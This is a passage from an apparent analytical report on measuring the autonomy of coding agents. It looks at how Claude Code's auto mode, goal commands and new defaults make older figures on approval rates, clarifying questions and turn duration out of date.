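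Anthropic may already have data from something close to this experiment, because Enterprise customers kept the old default for about six weeks after auto mode became the default for others. Anthropic could compare how the two groups' work changed, although Enterprise customers differ from the others in many ways.

For now, the claim is most convincing for tasks that an agent does reliably and a person can easily check. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest how many such tasks there may be. On tasks close to its time horizon of a little over two hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who could recognise the tasks it always completes could safely leave those to the model, but would gain nothing by giving it more freedom on the tasks it always fails.

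### Which findings may no longer hold

Much of the usage evidence predates the goal commands and new defaults of 2026.

| Evidence | When the data come from | Main changes since |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues' survey | July to October 2025 | Much stronger models, goal commands, automated approval |
| Anthropic's February study | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Auto mode, first as an option and then as the default; goal commands |
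| Jellyfish Research's data | Up to late April 2026 | Auto mode as the default |
| OpenAI's reports on its researchers | Up to autumn 2026 | None of these, but they cover one company's staff |

The approval figures are the most out of date. In early 2026, Claude Code users had to turn auto-approval on, so the rise from 20% to over 40% of sessions reflected users' choices. Most new sessions now start in auto mode, so a high share without manual approval would mainly show that people had kept the default. Also, full auto-approval in the February study meant that Claude ran without asking the user, whereas auto mode has a classifier that can block an action.

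Claude may also ask fewer questions now, because auto mode encourages it to keep working when a request is unclear. If so, fewer stops wouldn't mean Claude had become more certain. Stops for missing passwords have probably changed less, since no permission setting supplies a password.

Goal commands can make turn duration understate how long Claude works without human input. Suppose a user sets a goal and leaves, and Claude works through 20 ten-minute turns, with an evaluator prompting it to continue after each one. Nobody is involved for three hours and 20 minutes, but measuring each turn separately would record only 20 short turns. Jellyfish's method, which measures from one human input to the next, would come closer to the time the user was away.

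Although a turn may last only 45 seconds, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Someone could reach that total by giving short instructions all day or by leaving an agent running overnight, so the average doesn't show which way of working is becoming more common.
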